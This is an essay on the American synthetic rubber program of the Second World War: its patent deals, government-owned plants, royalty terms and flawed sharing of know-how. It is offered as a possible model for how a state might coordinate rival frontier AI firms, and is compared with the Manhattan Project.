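# The Second World War synthetic rubber program as a model for state coordination of rival AI firms

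## The rubber shortage and the firms that held the technology

The American synthetic rubber program was the federal government's effort during the Second World War to replace natural rubber with a manufactured substitute. It started small in 1940 and 1941, grew many times over in 1942, and comprised fifty-one plants by 1945. The government paid for and owned nearly all of the plants, and private companies ran them. Oil, chemical and tire firms, several of them direct rivals, supplied the patents and working knowledge, which they had before the government had a plan. Frontier AI firms, the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, are in a similar position, so the program interests people who ask how a state might direct them.

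### What the war cut off

On the eve of the war the United States used about half of the world's rubber, and rubber was its most valuable commodity import, according to *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, a history in the magazine American Affairs. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) puts the share that went into tires at 70 percent. A tank took roughly a ton of rubber and a battleship seventy-five tons, and the armed forces also needed rubber for hoses, life rafts, engine belts and insulated wire. At home, some 27 million passenger cars depended on rubber.

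The rubber tree, *Hevea brasiliensis*, is native to Brazil, but European colonial powers planted it in Asia from the 1870s, and by the late 1930s plantations in British Malaya, the Dutch East Indies, British India and French Indochina grew about 96 percent of the world's natural rubber. Attempts to grow it in the Americas had gone badly. Henry Ford began clearing land for a plantation in the Brazilian Amazon in 1928, but leaf blight killed the trees, and his company eventually sold out at a loss of about $20 million. The tire maker Firestone did better in Liberia, though Field calculates that its plantation there never met more than about 2 percent of American consumption.

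Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and soon held almost all of the rubber-growing region. Field estimates that the United States lost 97 percent of its supply; government investigators at the time put the loss at 90 percent. Americans consumed 591,000 long tons of natural rubber in 1939 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds) and 781,000 in 1941. Imports exceeded a million long tons in 1941 because the government was building a reserve, but totaled only 583,000 over the next four years combined. The reserve peaked at 634,000 long tons in April 1942, when the last ships from Asia arrived. That was less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate.

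That August President Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch and two scientists who ran universities, James Conant of Harvard and Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to establish the facts. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, counted 578,000 long tons of rubber in stock on July 1 and expected 53,000 more from imports by the start of 1944. They estimated military and other essential demand over the same eighteen months at 842,000 long tons. That left a gap of 211,000 long tons before counting passenger-car tires, which motorists were wearing out eight times faster than they were being replaced.

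Other sources of rubber were slow, small or inferior. Guayule, a desert shrub that yields rubber, takes four years to mature. Latin America supplied about 26,000 long tons of wild rubber in 1943. Factories could reclaim rubber from scrap, but a tread made from it lasted only 20 to 25 percent as long as one made from new natural rubber. Once the Asian plantations were lost, the only large new source within reach was synthetic rubber, and the country did not yet have the industry to make it. Conant and colleagues thought such an industry would normally take a dozen years to build, and they wanted it in under two.

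### How factories make GR-S

Natural rubber consists of long chain molecules, which the tree builds by joining many copies of a small unit, isoprene, in a process called polymerization. The chains are coiled and tangled, which lets the material stretch. Heating rubber with sulfur (vulcanization) ties the chains to one another, so that a tire keeps its shape. By the late nineteenth century chemists could polymerize isoprene in a laboratory, but nobody could produce isoprene cheaply in bulk, so they turned to its close relatives. The most useful was butadiene, a gas with four carbon atoms per molecule instead of isoprene's five.

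Butadiene makes a rubbery material on its own, and Soviet factories used it that way. Around 1929 chemists at IG Farben, the German chemical combine, found a better recipe that adds styrene to the chain. About three parts of butadiene to one of styrene give the general-purpose rubber that the Germans called Buna S and American officials called GR-S, for "government rubber-styrene". GR-S is chemically different from natural rubber, and in tests up to 1942 its treads lasted about 90 percent as long. It also took roughly a third longer to process, and makers of heavy truck and combat tires still had to blend in some natural rubber, so the stockpile of natural rubber remained important after the synthetic plants opened.

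A GR-S industry therefore needed plants to make styrene, plants to make butadiene, and plants to combine the two. Chemical companies already sold styrene, and planners expected little trouble making it or combining it with butadiene. Butadiene was the difficulty. Field points out that it had no other commercial use, so few people had experience making it and there was no existing output to divert. Oil refineries produced some as a by-product of high-temperature cracking (breaking up heavy oil with heat), but Conant and colleagues judged that getting enough this way would have required excessively large plants and produced a mass of other, unwanted products.

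Butadiene, which has six hydrogen atoms per molecule, can be made by removing hydrogen from butane, which has ten and is plentiful in natural gas, or from butylene, a refinery by-product that has eight. The reaction is simple in principle, but it takes great heat and special catalysts, and a single butadiene plant in the program required more than 600 engineering drawings. Butadiene can also be made from alcohol, by joining two small molecules and removing water and hydrogen, and the choice between petroleum and alcohol became one of the program's most bitter disputes. Field writes that Jersey Standard, the oil company that promoted the petroleum route, started from isobutylene, but according to the chemistry that Conant and colleagues set out, isobutylene cannot become butadiene, and the starting material was the closely related butylene. Since three-quarters of GR-S is butadiene, any shortage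 of butadiene meant a shortage of rubber. About half of the government's investment in synthetic rubber eventually went into butadiene plants.

### How Jersey Standard got the German patents

Standard Oil Company (New Jersey), or Jersey Standard, neither made nor used rubber, and it entered the business through a deal about gasoline. By the mid-1920s the German firms that became IG Farben could make motor fuel from low-grade coal. Jersey Standard wanted the process both to get more gasoline out of crude oil and as insurance in case oil discoveries fell behind demand, according to Solo (1959), *Synthetic Rubber*, an economist's study for a US Senate subcommittee. In agreements of 1927 and 1929 it bought control of the process outside Germany. Solo values the stock it paid at $65 million, while Wyzanski (1945), *Standard Oil Co. v. Markham*, the ruling of the federal judge who later tried a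 lawsuit over the patents, gives over $35 million in stock and cash. The two may have valued the shares differently.

The partners also agreed that IG Farben would have priority in chemicals worldwide and Jersey Standard would lead in oil everywhere except Germany, according to the Nuremberg trial record in the Mazal Library, an online archive. Chemicals made from oil fell between the two fields, and in 1930 the firms set up a joint company, Jasco, to handle them. Its stated aim, according to the record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, was to develop new chemical processes as equal partners. Each firm owned half of Jasco, but the one that brought in a process was to receive five-eighths of its proceeds and the other three-eighths.

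IG Farben's older process for making butadiene started from coal and limestone, so the Jasco agreement did not cover it. Rubber came within Jasco's field only when the company began to develop methods that started from oil and gas, and Jersey Standard acquired a minority interest in Buna. Wyzanski found, however, that the Jasco contract obliged the partners only to negotiate terms for each new process, and that when IG Farben submitted its Buna work, as it stood before 1934, it gave Jasco only informal permission to experiment.

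By then the Nazi government had made synthetic rubber a central part of its plan for a self-sufficient Germany, and IG Farben needed official consent for what it did with Buna abroad. One of its directors wanted to sell the rights to the British and Dutch interests behind the natural rubber cartel, who would have paid to protect the price of their product. Frank Howard, who ran Jersey Standard's research and patent dealings, opposed the sale. From 1938 German experts came to the United States with test data, compounding methods and finished tires, and tried to interest American tire makers in Buna.

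War in Europe forced a settlement. In the last week of September 1939 Howard met IG Farben's representative, Dr. Ringer, at The Hague, and they wrote a memorandum dividing the jointly held patents by territory. Jersey Standard was to have the United States and the British and French empires, and IG Farben the rest of the world. Solo reports the deal in those terms, but Wyzanski, who had the documents and Howard's testimony, concluded that the memorandum did not describe it accurately. He found that IG Farben let the American side hold nominal title to the Jasco patents but kept the real ownership, and could have the patents back at the end of the war or on demand. According to the trial record in the Mazal Library, he and, in 1947, the appeals court held that the Hague transactions were shams. Wyzanski's version deserves more weight because he tested it against evidence from both companies'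 files.

This had little effect in the United States over the next two years. The papers that Ringer brought to The Hague did not include the Buna patents, but IG Farben delivered assignments of them to Jasco in December 1939 and June 1940. Jersey Standard announced in February 1940 that it had the American rights, according to a Nevada Appeal column on the paper's old news. It dealt with other companies on that basis until an antitrust settlement in March 1942 opened the patents to all applicants.

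The patents came without the know-how, meaning the recipes and operating data that let a company run a process without years of trial and error. In a letter on the eve of the Hague meeting, which the Mazal Library also holds, Ringer passed on an instruction that there would be no exchange of experience. In 1940 IG Farben refused to tell Jersey Standard anything about its polymerization units, although the Americans had shared every detail of their research on another rubber, butyl. Jersey Standard thus had the legal right to make Buna S and some knowledge of how it behaved in tires, but no working design for a plant.

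### What the other American firms had

Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and United States Rubber, known as the Big Four, dominated the American rubber business. Their interest in synthetic rubber varied, but two had developed their own, Goodrich with Ameripol and Goodyear with Chemigum. Jersey Standard regarded both as versions of Buna N, an oil-resistant rubber made with acrylonitrile instead of styrene, and said that its deal with IG Farben gave it the American rights to Buna N as well.

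The chemical company DuPont developed neoprene without relying on German technology. The American Chemical Society calls neoprene the first synthetic rubber made in the United States and dates it to 1932, though Thiokol, an oil-proof material on sale from 1930, also has a claim if it counts as a rubber. Neoprene was the only synthetic that fully matched natural rubber in heavy-duty tires, but making it took a great deal of electricity and scarce material. Jersey Standard had its own synthetic, butyl, which two of its chemists invented in 1937. Butyl held air very well but wore badly as a tread. *Synthetic Rubbers*, Wood's survey for the National Bureau of Standards, classified twenty-nine commercial varieties, but total output was small. De Guzman (2008), in *History of the synthetic rubber industry*, puts American production in 1941 at barely 8,000 metric tons, most of it unfit for tires.

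Sources differ on why the government chose GR-S (Buna S). American Affairs argues that only Buna S could be made from common raw materials, produce adequate tires, and come anywhere near natural rubber in cost. Field stresses Jersey Standard's legal pressure on the tire companies before Pearl Harbor. In tests, GR-S treads lasted about twice as long as butyl ones, which supports the technical explanation but does not rule out the influence of legal pressure.

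No company could have built the industry alone. Jersey Standard had the patents and the oil chemistry, while the tire companies knew how to compound rubber and build tires from it, and would be the customers. Howard understood this, and when Paul Litchfield, the president of Goodyear, sought an exclusive license for Buna, Howard refused because it would alienate the other tire makers. In January 1940 Jersey Standard proposed a cooperative company, in which it would hold 51 percent and the tire companies could share the rest. It wanted to keep control because it suspected that the tire companies wanted synthetic rubber mainly as a threat to hold down the price of natural rubber. Three months later it dropped the plan, ostensibly for fear of the antitrust laws. Solo thought the plan was the only real chance of a privately built industry, and observed that the industry that did emerge was still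 "a sort of producer's cooperative, financed and sponsored by the Government".

### The public bodies and the starting date

Several agencies shared responsibility for rubber. Jersey Standard made its first approach to the Army and Navy Munitions Board, which planned the supply of strategic materials, in January 1939. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency dating from the Depression, provided the money. Jesse Jones, a Houston businessman who also became Secretary of Commerce in 1940, dominated the RFC throughout. Its subsidiary the Rubber Reserve Company, founded in June 1940, bought natural rubber and later managed the synthetic program and bought the plants' output. Another RFC subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, financed and owned the plants and leased them to the companies that ran them. Responsibility for war production passed from an advisory commission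 in 1940 to the Office of Production Management in 1941 and then, in January 1942, to the War Production Board (WPB), which allocated materials and set targets. Baruch, Conant and Compton, usually known as the Baruch Committee, recommended putting one official in charge of the whole rubber program, and in September 1942 William Jeffers, a railroad president, became Rubber Director.

None of these bodies knew much about making rubber. According to Solo, the government generally lacked technical focus, and in 1939 it had no office that could even identify what a synthetic rubber industry would require. In 1942, when more than $600 million had been committed, the Baruch Committee found that the agencies were relying on one part-time technical adviser and committees drawn from industry.

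At first, the government's Rubber Reserve Company dealt mainly with natural rubber. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, an earlier version of his paper, reports that the company's minutes from its first meeting on June 29, 1940, to the end of 1941 deal almost entirely with the price, shipping and insurance of natural rubber. Yet short accounts often say that the synthetic rubber program began in 1942, after Pearl Harbor, and that the government created the company to run it. De Guzman, for instance, traces the company's founding partly to the poor state of American synthetic output.

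In August 1940 a government committee had already proposed a synthetic rubber program of 100,000 tons a year, which Jones cut back. In May 1941 he called seven companies to Washington and set out the terms: the government would finance and own the plants, the companies would run them, and the Rubber Reserve Company would try to arrange patent sharing. By September work had begun on three GR-S plants with a combined capacity of 40,000 tons. The basic bargain between the state and the firms was therefore in place before the United States entered the war and before any rubber shipments had been lost. The program expanded enormously in 1942.

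Private companies already owned the knowledge needed to make synthetic rubber, and they had competing claims and commercial plans of their own. The same is true now of the knowledge of how to train frontier AI models. In the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb and often the first example people think of when they picture a government taking charge of a powerful new technology, the state commissioned most of the knowledge along with the factories. When private companies own the knowledge, a government has to bargain for what it needs as well as pay for it, which is why people look for precedents like the rubber program.

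## How rival firms were bound into one program

The government made two bargains with the companies, one over the factories and one over the knowledge of how to run them. The factory bargain came first and was easier to reach. Jesse Jones and his officials at the RFC had settled its main terms by May 1941, after giving up on a version that left part of the cost with the companies. The bargain over knowledge took longer, as serious talks began after Pearl Harbor and the last big dispute ended only in 1943. It resulted in a collection of separate agreements, each for one stage of manufacture or one type of rubber.

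### Who paid for the plants and who ran them

Under the RFC's first plan, of November 1940, each of the Big Four tire companies would build a plant to make rubber from butadiene and styrene. Each could choose which tire rubber to make, had to find its own butadiene, and would use the rubber itself. Solo reports that the government would have paid 75 percent of the direct cost and the company 25 percent. According to American Affairs, a company would name a fixed price per pound, and the RFC would buy the rubber at that price and sell it back at the lower market rate for natural rubber. Jones hoped the companies would bid against one another and narrow the gap between the two prices.

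This had advantages, since nobody in the government could compare products and processes, and a company that had to put the rubber into its own tires had good reason to make rubber that worked. But Solo thought the guarantee against operating losses gave the companies' technicians little reason to think about cost. RFC officials found the bids too expensive, and in March 1941 they offered instead to pay for four small rubber plants, with no butadiene plants to supply them. The companies objected. Howard of Jersey Standard wrote to the Office of Production Management that empty plants and paper designs would not prepare anyone for an emergency, and that the country should develop at least three ways of making butadiene and two of making styrene.

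When Jones met with Jersey Standard, the Big Four, DuPont and the chemical company Union Carbide on May 21, 1941, he dropped the idea of sharing the cost. Each company now built its plant entirely at the government's expense, then leased it for five years at a dollar a year and ran it. The RFC also paid the operating expenses and contracted to buy the output at negotiated prices. According to American Affairs, plants on these terms accounted for about 95 percent of the country's peak wartime rubber production.

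Solo describes the operators' pay as cost plus a fee. If a company with a fixed fee of $300,000 spends $10 million a year running a plant, the government pays it $10.3 million. If its costs fall to $9 million or rise to $11 million, it receives $9.3 million or $11.3 million, and its profit is still $300,000. Few companies would have risked their own money on untested processes for a product that might have no peacetime market, and these contracts removed that risk. They also removed the ordinary reward for running a plant cheaply. Some contracts may have worked differently, since the later royalty terms for butadiene apply only to supply contracts with "payments specifically based on cost of production", which implies that there were others.

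The RFC created the Rubber Reserve Company, which bought the output, under a law that let it set up corporations to acquire strategic materials, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, a guide to government collections of technical literature. The company approached synthetic rubber as a purchaser would. At the May meeting, someone suggested hiring a leading engineer to advise on the program or even run it, but the RFC did not do so, and its bankers stayed in charge.

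That meeting produced a small program to try out several products and processes and then expand with the best of them. Pearl Harbor cut the trial short. No butadiene plant was under construction when 1942 began, but on January 12 the government announced a target of 400,000 tons. It reached that target mostly by giving larger assignments to companies already in the program. It also let new companies choose their own methods, with mixed results. Koppers, new to butadiene, received an assignment of 40,000 tons and picked a process that started from benzol, which was very scarce. Five months later the government canceled the assignment.

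In March 1942 the target rose toward 700,000 tons. Eight more oil companies joined, and Dow Chemical became the third company to make styrene. The final stage, combining butadiene and styrene, remained with the Big Four until that summer, when General Tire and two cooperatives of smaller rubber companies, Copolymer Corporation and National Synthetic Rubber Corporation, each received authority to build and run a 30,000-ton plant. Under the dollar-a-year leases, a small company could enter the business without raising the money for a plant, but it lacked experience.

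The government contracted with each company separately, which made it hard to carry out any plan that involved several of them. In February 1942 the Office of the Petroleum Coordinator, which supervised the oil industry, proposed using idle refinery equipment to produce butadiene quickly. Officials would move equipment between refineries and send half-finished materials from plant to plant, as if the industry were a single business. Small refineries would take part only if the government bought everything the process made, because butadiene was only 2 to 5 percent of the output and they had no way to sell small lots of the rest. The RFC disliked buying this way and did not agree to it for another six months. Solo adds that the Rubber Reserve Company could not have managed such a scheme itself and did not want to hand over its powers to an agency that could.

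### One recipe and a standard plant

All of the Big Four tire companies ended up with Buna S, though in theory they could choose their own rubber. Firestone and United States Rubber had already licensed it from Jersey Standard and committed to using that company's butadiene. Goodrich and Goodyear had begun with rubbers of their own, but Jersey Standard could threaten them with patent suits and offer Buna S licenses as the way out, and both eventually accepted. American Affairs reports that the RFC named Buna S as the program's rubber in May 1941, and that in February 1942 the Big Four agreed with the Rubber Reserve Company to make it to Jersey Standard's recipe and to standardize their factory plans.

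According to Conant and colleagues, the Rubber Reserve Company decided in May 1942 to standardize all new plants for combining butadiene and styrene, mainly to save scarce construction materials. But in September the Big Four were still using four different designs of their own. The standard design was a compromise between four groups of engineers, and no one had ever operated a plant built to it. Conant and colleagues seriously doubted that it combined the best ideas of each group, and asked the government to finish one standard plant as fast as possible so that operators could learn from it.

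They wanted only partial standardization, because a common design saves steel and drawing time but repeats any flaw in every plant. They recommended that smaller companies run some of the standard plants, while the Big Four could expand with their own designs if they preferred. They expected engineers to work harder on plants they had designed themselves, and wrote that "pride of authorship" was as strong among technical men as among artists. They also wanted complete exchange of information and as much competition as possible in research and operation, a combination they described as the normal condition of laboratory science.

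### What to do about the patents

Government plants would use patented processes, and the patent owners would have a claim on the value of every pound the plants made. The companies running the plants would often need patents and skills that belonged to others. Nobody could say in advance which inventions would matter, because engineers had not yet designed most of the plants. Some of the most useful knowledge, such as formulas for compounding rubber (mixing it with other ingredients before shaping it), was secret and not covered by patents.

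According to Solo, one option the government rejected was to seize the companies' patents and leave them to claim compensation in court. He thought the companies would have fought this hard. The government did seize German patents. The Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy-owned assets, took IG Farben's Buna patents, although Jersey Standard said they were its own and never gave up the claim. But a company can hold the patent on a process without knowing how to run it, as Jersey Standard had already found with IG Farben. Solo wondered how much use American industry had made of the seized German patents without this know-how, and left the question open.

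The government could also have made every participant put its patents into a common pool, with arbitrators setting the royalties once experience had shown what each invention was worth. The royalties would probably have been fairer, but the owners would have joined and the government would have built the plants before either knew how much those royalties would be. In 1940 Jersey Standard had proposed its own scheme, in which all patent holders would license one another and share the royalties, with Jersey Standard taking the largest share. It set the plan aside when the government took over.

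The Rubber Reserve Company preferred to settle the price of using the companies' inventions at the start. It wanted to limit what the government might owe, ensure that postwar buyers of the plants could get the patents and know-how to run them, and secure rights in publicly funded research. It therefore negotiated terms covering the companies' existing inventions and those they would make during the program. Where royalties were due, it generally paid one flat amount and let the companies divide it.

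In some of the agreements, the owners licensed the Rubber Reserve Company itself, which could pass the license on to any company working for the program. In others, the government approved private arrangements between companies and required them to license newcomers without discrimination. Under the first kind of agreement, a newcomer could get its license from the government, but under the second it had to rely on terms its competitors had negotiated.

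### When the pooling happened

Accounts give different dates for the patent pool, mainly because there was never a single pool. American Affairs reports that on December 19, 1941, Attorney General Francis Biddle approved a plan to exempt the rubber companies from the antitrust laws so that they could share patents. Time magazine went further in a wartime report on Congress's questioning of Jones, saying that all American owners, including Jersey Standard, pooled their patents in the Rubber Reserve Company that day after "nudges" from the Justice Department.

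The agreements cannot all date from December 1941, because the styrene agreement came in March 1942, the compounding agreement in July and the butadiene agreement in September. An agreement between Jersey Standard and the Big Four to license Buna S without royalties probably does date from December. Solo places such an agreement before the others but does not date it.

According to American Affairs, the Big Four and the Rubber Reserve Company made a secret patent-sharing agreement in February 1942 that also committed the companies to a common recipe and standard plans.

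The case for March 26, 1942, as the date of the pooling is weaker. A day earlier, a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) had ended the government's antitrust suit over Jersey Standard's dealings with IG Farben. The Senate Special Committee Investigating the National Defense Program (1942), under Senator Harry Truman, was holding hearings on the same dealings, apparently including one on the 26th. Neither event created a pool, but the settlement did open Jersey Standard's patents to other companies, which may be why the date became associated with the pooling.

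### What each agreement provided

The terms, which Solo takes largely from the Rubber Reserve Company's own report on 1940 to 1945, were most generous for Buna S. A company that agreed to give the government technical help had to grant a general license under its own patents for making general-purpose Buna rubber and supply its technical information through a uniform reporting system. In return, it received a free license under all the Buna patents that the Rubber Reserve Company held or could license. After the dispute over who owned the original patents ended in 1943, Jersey Standard let the Rubber Reserve Company use its Buna S patents without charge until they expired. The Rubber Reserve Company could also license them, free and permanently, to any company that helped the war program and shared its own patents on similar terms.

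The Big Four made a similar agreement on compounding on July 3, 1942. Each licensed the Rubber Reserve Company, which licensed the other three, and no one paid royalties. They also set up a technical committee to exchange information and advise the government. Tire makers kept their compounding formulas secret, so this was a real concession, though at first only these four companies benefited.

Rubbers that belonged to a single company needed separate agreements. The Rubber Reserve Company made one with DuPont for neoprene, one with the Thiokol Corporation for its product, and one with Jersey Standard for butyl. Solo describes only the butyl agreement, saying the other two had little bearing on the later program. It licensed the Rubber Reserve Company and the companies working for it to use every butyl invention that Jersey Standard made up to six months after the fighting ended. Use was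 free during the war, with a royalty on sales to begin afterwards. Licensees could also get the know-how, but had to pay "reasonable compensation" for it.

Jersey Standard thus did better on butyl than on Buna S, probably because a company with a secure claim to a technology could hold out for payment. Its own chemists had invented butyl, while its title to Buna S rested on the doubtful transactions with IG Farben, and the government had already seized the patents.

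Goodyear, United States Rubber and DuPont also had smaller agreements, with royalties, over particular patents or materials. Before the government would reimburse a company's research, the company had to sign a separate patent agreement letting the Rubber Reserve Company and those it chose use any resulting synthetic rubber invention without being sued for infringement. Universities and companies with research subsidies similarly gave the government free patent rights.

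The styrene agreement (March 4, 1942) and the butadiene agreement (September 5, 1942) gave the government no license of its own. The government promised to pay producers one-eighth of a cent per pound on top of their costs, and this payment was the upper limit on all royalty claims. The producer kept the money, but another company could claim a share if it showed that the plant was using its patents. The Rubber Reserve Company's technical adviser would try to mediate any dispute. If he failed, the dispute went to an arbitrator whom both sides accepted or whom the senior judge of the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals selected. These settlements would not bind anyone once the agreement ended.

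The royalties were small compared with the more than $600 million that the government had committed to synthetic rubber by September 1942. The target that Conant and colleagues found in force that month was 705,000 long tons of GR-S a year. Planners assumed that 100 short tons of butadiene (a short ton is 2,000 pounds) would make about 110 long tons of GR-S, so the target needed about 641,000 short tons of butadiene. At one-eighth of a cent per pound, the royalty on that comes to $1.6 million a year. Solo complained that neither the Rubber Reserve Company nor anyone else had explained how they judged whether one-eighth of a cent was a fair price.

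A supplementary agreement covered the main petroleum route to butadiene, in which catalysts remove hydrogen from butane or butylene. The industry parties were Jersey Standard, Shell (with the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg), Phillips Petroleum (with the engineering firm Lummus) and Universal Oil Products, which developed refining processes. The oil companies among them licensed one another free of charge. New companies that ran government plants with these processes had to pay, and the rates rose once they stopped producing for the war.

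| What a new licensee paid | Made for the Rubber Reserve Company during the agreement | Made for the Rubber Reserve Company afterwards | Made for its own use or for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene, catalytic processes | 1/8 cent a pound | 3/16 cent a pound | 3/8 cent a pound |
| Styrene | 1/8 cent a pound | 2.5 percent of cost or sale price | 5 percent of sale price |

Butyl had a different royalty scale. After the royalty-free wartime period, the rate was 5 percent of net sales until total output passed 100,000 long tons, 4 percent until it passed 200,000, and 3 percent after that.

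On these terms, a new butadiene operator that used the petroleum group's processes would owe one-eighth of a cent a pound during the war, the same amount the government paid it for royalties. Companies that had signed the supplementary agreement, however, could use one another's processes and keep the government's payment. If the new operator later made butadiene for the open market, its rate would triple. Solo considered the promises to postwar buyers so vague that they guaranteed almost nothing.

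### How know-how moved

Licenses gave the companies permission to use inventions, but they also needed recipes, operating data and advice. They shared this information about Buna S through a committee of Jersey Standard and the Big Four, and about compounding through the committee of the Big Four. Solo thought the committees worked well enough while only their member companies were involved. The early plants also stood near tire factories, so rubber makers and tire makers could easily talk to each other. From early 1942 the government put new plants near the sources of butadiene, because finished rubber was cheaper to ship than its ingredients. By then the original plants could pass on what they had learned.

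Companies outside the committees fared much worse. Under the July compounding agreement, only the Rubber Reserve Company could give the Big Four's information to other rubber companies, and for about six weeks it did not. The Rubber Branch of the WPB, which wanted to train the whole industry to use GR-S, had to ask repeatedly before the company released the information. Conant and colleagues reported on September 10 that full information had reached all companies only in the previous few days, nearly ten weeks after the agreement. The delay came while General Tire and the two cooperatives were preparing to enter the business. It also hurt the war effort, since each improvement in compounding reduced the need to blend scarce natural rubber into heavy tires.

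For butadiene and styrene, companies shared technical information through one man, Dr. Weidlein, the Rubber Reserve Company's technical adviser. They had to submit their information to him, and he could pass any part of it to another company if he thought that "necessary or desirable". He held the post part-time while directing the Mellon Institute, a research institute in Pittsburgh. He was also Rubber Reserve's entire technical staff and mediated royalty disputes. He told Conant and colleagues that he had asked more than once for an adequate staff and had not got one.

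The request procedure would have hampered even a diligent adviser. A company had to know that a rival possessed a particular set of data before it could ask for it, and then had to justify the request. Companies that had worked together for years had a fair idea of what the others were doing, but a newcomer could hardly ask about a result it had never heard of, and it could not search the adviser's records. No one was responsible for reading all the plants' data and telling one plant when another had solved a problem it still had. Solo concluded that the system defeated the purpose of pooling knowledge in a crisis. His criticism applies mainly to the general butadiene agreement and to styrene, because under the supplementary butadiene agreement patent owners dealt directly with their licensees.

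The same bottleneck may explain why American officials did not pursue a Soviet offer of help. In February 1942 the Soviet government, whose factories had been making synthetic rubber for about ten years, offered to send experts, blueprints and production data. The Rubber Reserve Company referred the offer to Weidlein, who, according to Solo, shelved it. Conant and colleagues asked why nobody had followed it up and got no satisfactory answer. They thought plants using the Russian process might otherwise have been well on the way to completion by September.

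This part of the record bears most directly on frontier AI firms, which keep much of what they know about training models secret. A government that only arranged for them to license patents to one another would gain little. It would need people who could read the firms' technical records and judge what to pass on, and the Rubber Reserve Company had no such people.

### How a better process could cost its operator money

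The government intended the payment of an eighth of a cent as a simple way to compensate inventors. Solo's sharpest criticism was that it discouraged the operators of butadiene and styrene plants from using the best available process.

At one-eighth of a cent a pound, the government would pay the operator of a plant making 50,000 long tons (112 million pounds) of butadiene a year $140,000 annually for royalties. The operator would keep all of it if the plant used only the operator's own patents. If a rival had patented a process that saved one cent a pound, adopting it would cut the plant's costs by $1.12 million a year, but the whole saving would go to the government, which reimburses those costs. The rival could also claim a share of the $140,000. The operator might lose $70,000 if the new process accounted for half of the patented technology in the plant, or the full $140,000 if it replaced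 everything. The operator would gain nothing to offset this loss because its fee would stay the same.

In an ordinary market, the operator would save $1.12 million, pay the rival for a license, and still be well ahead. Under the rubber program, it still had to pay for the license but did not keep the saving. The government could have fixed this by letting the operator keep one-eighth of the saving, or $140,000, so that the operator lost nothing even in the worst case. It could also have paid the rival directly and left the operator's payment unchanged. Either way, the government would have kept $980,000 of the $1.12 million.

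How much harm the royalty did in practice is uncertain. Solo argues from the terms of the contracts and gives no example of an operator that turned down a better process to protect its royalty. One-eighth of a cent was also a small part of the price of butadiene, which cost 10.5 cents a pound from petroleum plants even in 1945, according to American Affairs. Engineers in wartime had other reasons to want a plant to run well. Licenses were free for Buna S and compounding, and between the oil companies that signed the supplementary agreement, so operators could use a rival's method there without paying for it. The penalty applied to styrene and to butadiene made outside that group.

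The more serious weakness was that no one but the operator could make the switch happen. The rival had a reason to promote its process, because it would collect part of the royalty, but it did not run the plant. The government would save the $1.12 million, but it had no engineers of its own to compare plants' methods and insist on the better one. The operator had the knowledge and control to switch, but it had two financial reasons not to. Keeping its own process protected its royalty, and a company that built its own patented improvements into a government plant would be the natural buyer when the plant came up for sale.

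The flat rate covered future patents as well as existing ones, so a company that found a cheaper method after signing received no more from the government than one that had found nothing. Reimbursement for research depended on what a company spent, whether or not the work succeeded. Solo thought the officials had "confused" incentive with payoff, because they asked whether the companies were satisfied with the money when they should have asked whether it would lead them to invent.

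## The main views on which precedent fits AI

The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission is a Department of Energy program that joins the national laboratories, federal supercomputers and government data into one AI platform for scientific research. People who want a national AI effort usually make the same comparison, and very few mention synthetic rubber. Yet the two wartime programs treated private companies very differently, although they hired some of the same ones.

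### How the Manhattan Project used companies

When the war began, university physicists held the knowledge behind the atomic bomb and had published much of it, and no company owned a process for making one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts the government's slow start in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt by letter in 1939, and a committee on uranium followed, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding. For months in 1941, the committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible, and the full-scale effort began only that December.

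The Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942. Under General Leslie Groves, it acquired land, signed contracts with industry, arranged power and water, and in under two years built what were in effect whole cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. Jake Kwon, an Army major general, and Benjamin Jensen describe this work in *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where Jensen works.

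DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford at cost plus a one-dollar fee, and Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Both companies had attended Jones's rubber meeting in May 1941. M. W. Kellogg, the engineering firm that worked with Shell on butadiene, formed a subsidiary to design the plant that Union Carbide ran.

In both the synthetic rubber program and the Manhattan Project, the government owned the factories and companies ran them. The government had to negotiate licenses for synthetic rubber because the oil and tire companies had made or bought their inventions before the program began. DuPont supplied engineers and managers for the bomb work, but it had no earlier claim on the physics and agreed to leave the patents to the government. The government took title to most inventions from that work and filed patent applications on them in secret.

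The Army divided the atomic bomb project into compartments, so that most workers knew only what their own jobs required. Its counterintelligence chief, Major John Lansdale Jr., ran a network that cleared workers and watched each site. Most members of Congress did not know about the project, and Harry Truman, who became vice president in January 1945, received a full briefing only after he became president that April. The rubber program had its own secrets, such as the tire companies' formulas, but Congress debated the program in open hearings throughout the spring of 1942.

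### Rubber as a model for coordinating rivals

Nobody appears to have published a full argument that the rubber program is the right model for AI. The parts of such an argument can be found in the work of people who admire the program as industrial policy and of people who want AI companies to act together as an industry.

American Affairs belongs to the first group. It calls the program a triumph and recommends it as a guide to building supply chains quickly, but its concern is critical minerals and medicines, after China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. It draws four lessons. Leaders have to persuade groups with different interests that the danger justifies the expense, and they need a stockpile to last until new factories open, which takes years. One official should have authority over the whole effort. The government also needs industry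 experts who know the technology, but it should not become so close to them that their influence corrupts the program. The magazine acknowledges that the rubber program did not do all this from the start, and describes it as a wonder that the program succeeded at all.

Benson Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in the Hamiltonian Journal, comes closest to applying this tradition to AI. Pham wants a national project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. He begins by noting that Roosevelt did not nationalize Detroit's factories in 1940. Under the War Production Board, Pham writes, the government financed plants and guaranteed purchases, while industry executives held the top jobs and companies kept control of operations. His essay mentions rubber only as something American power no longer depends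 on, now that computing and energy matter more.

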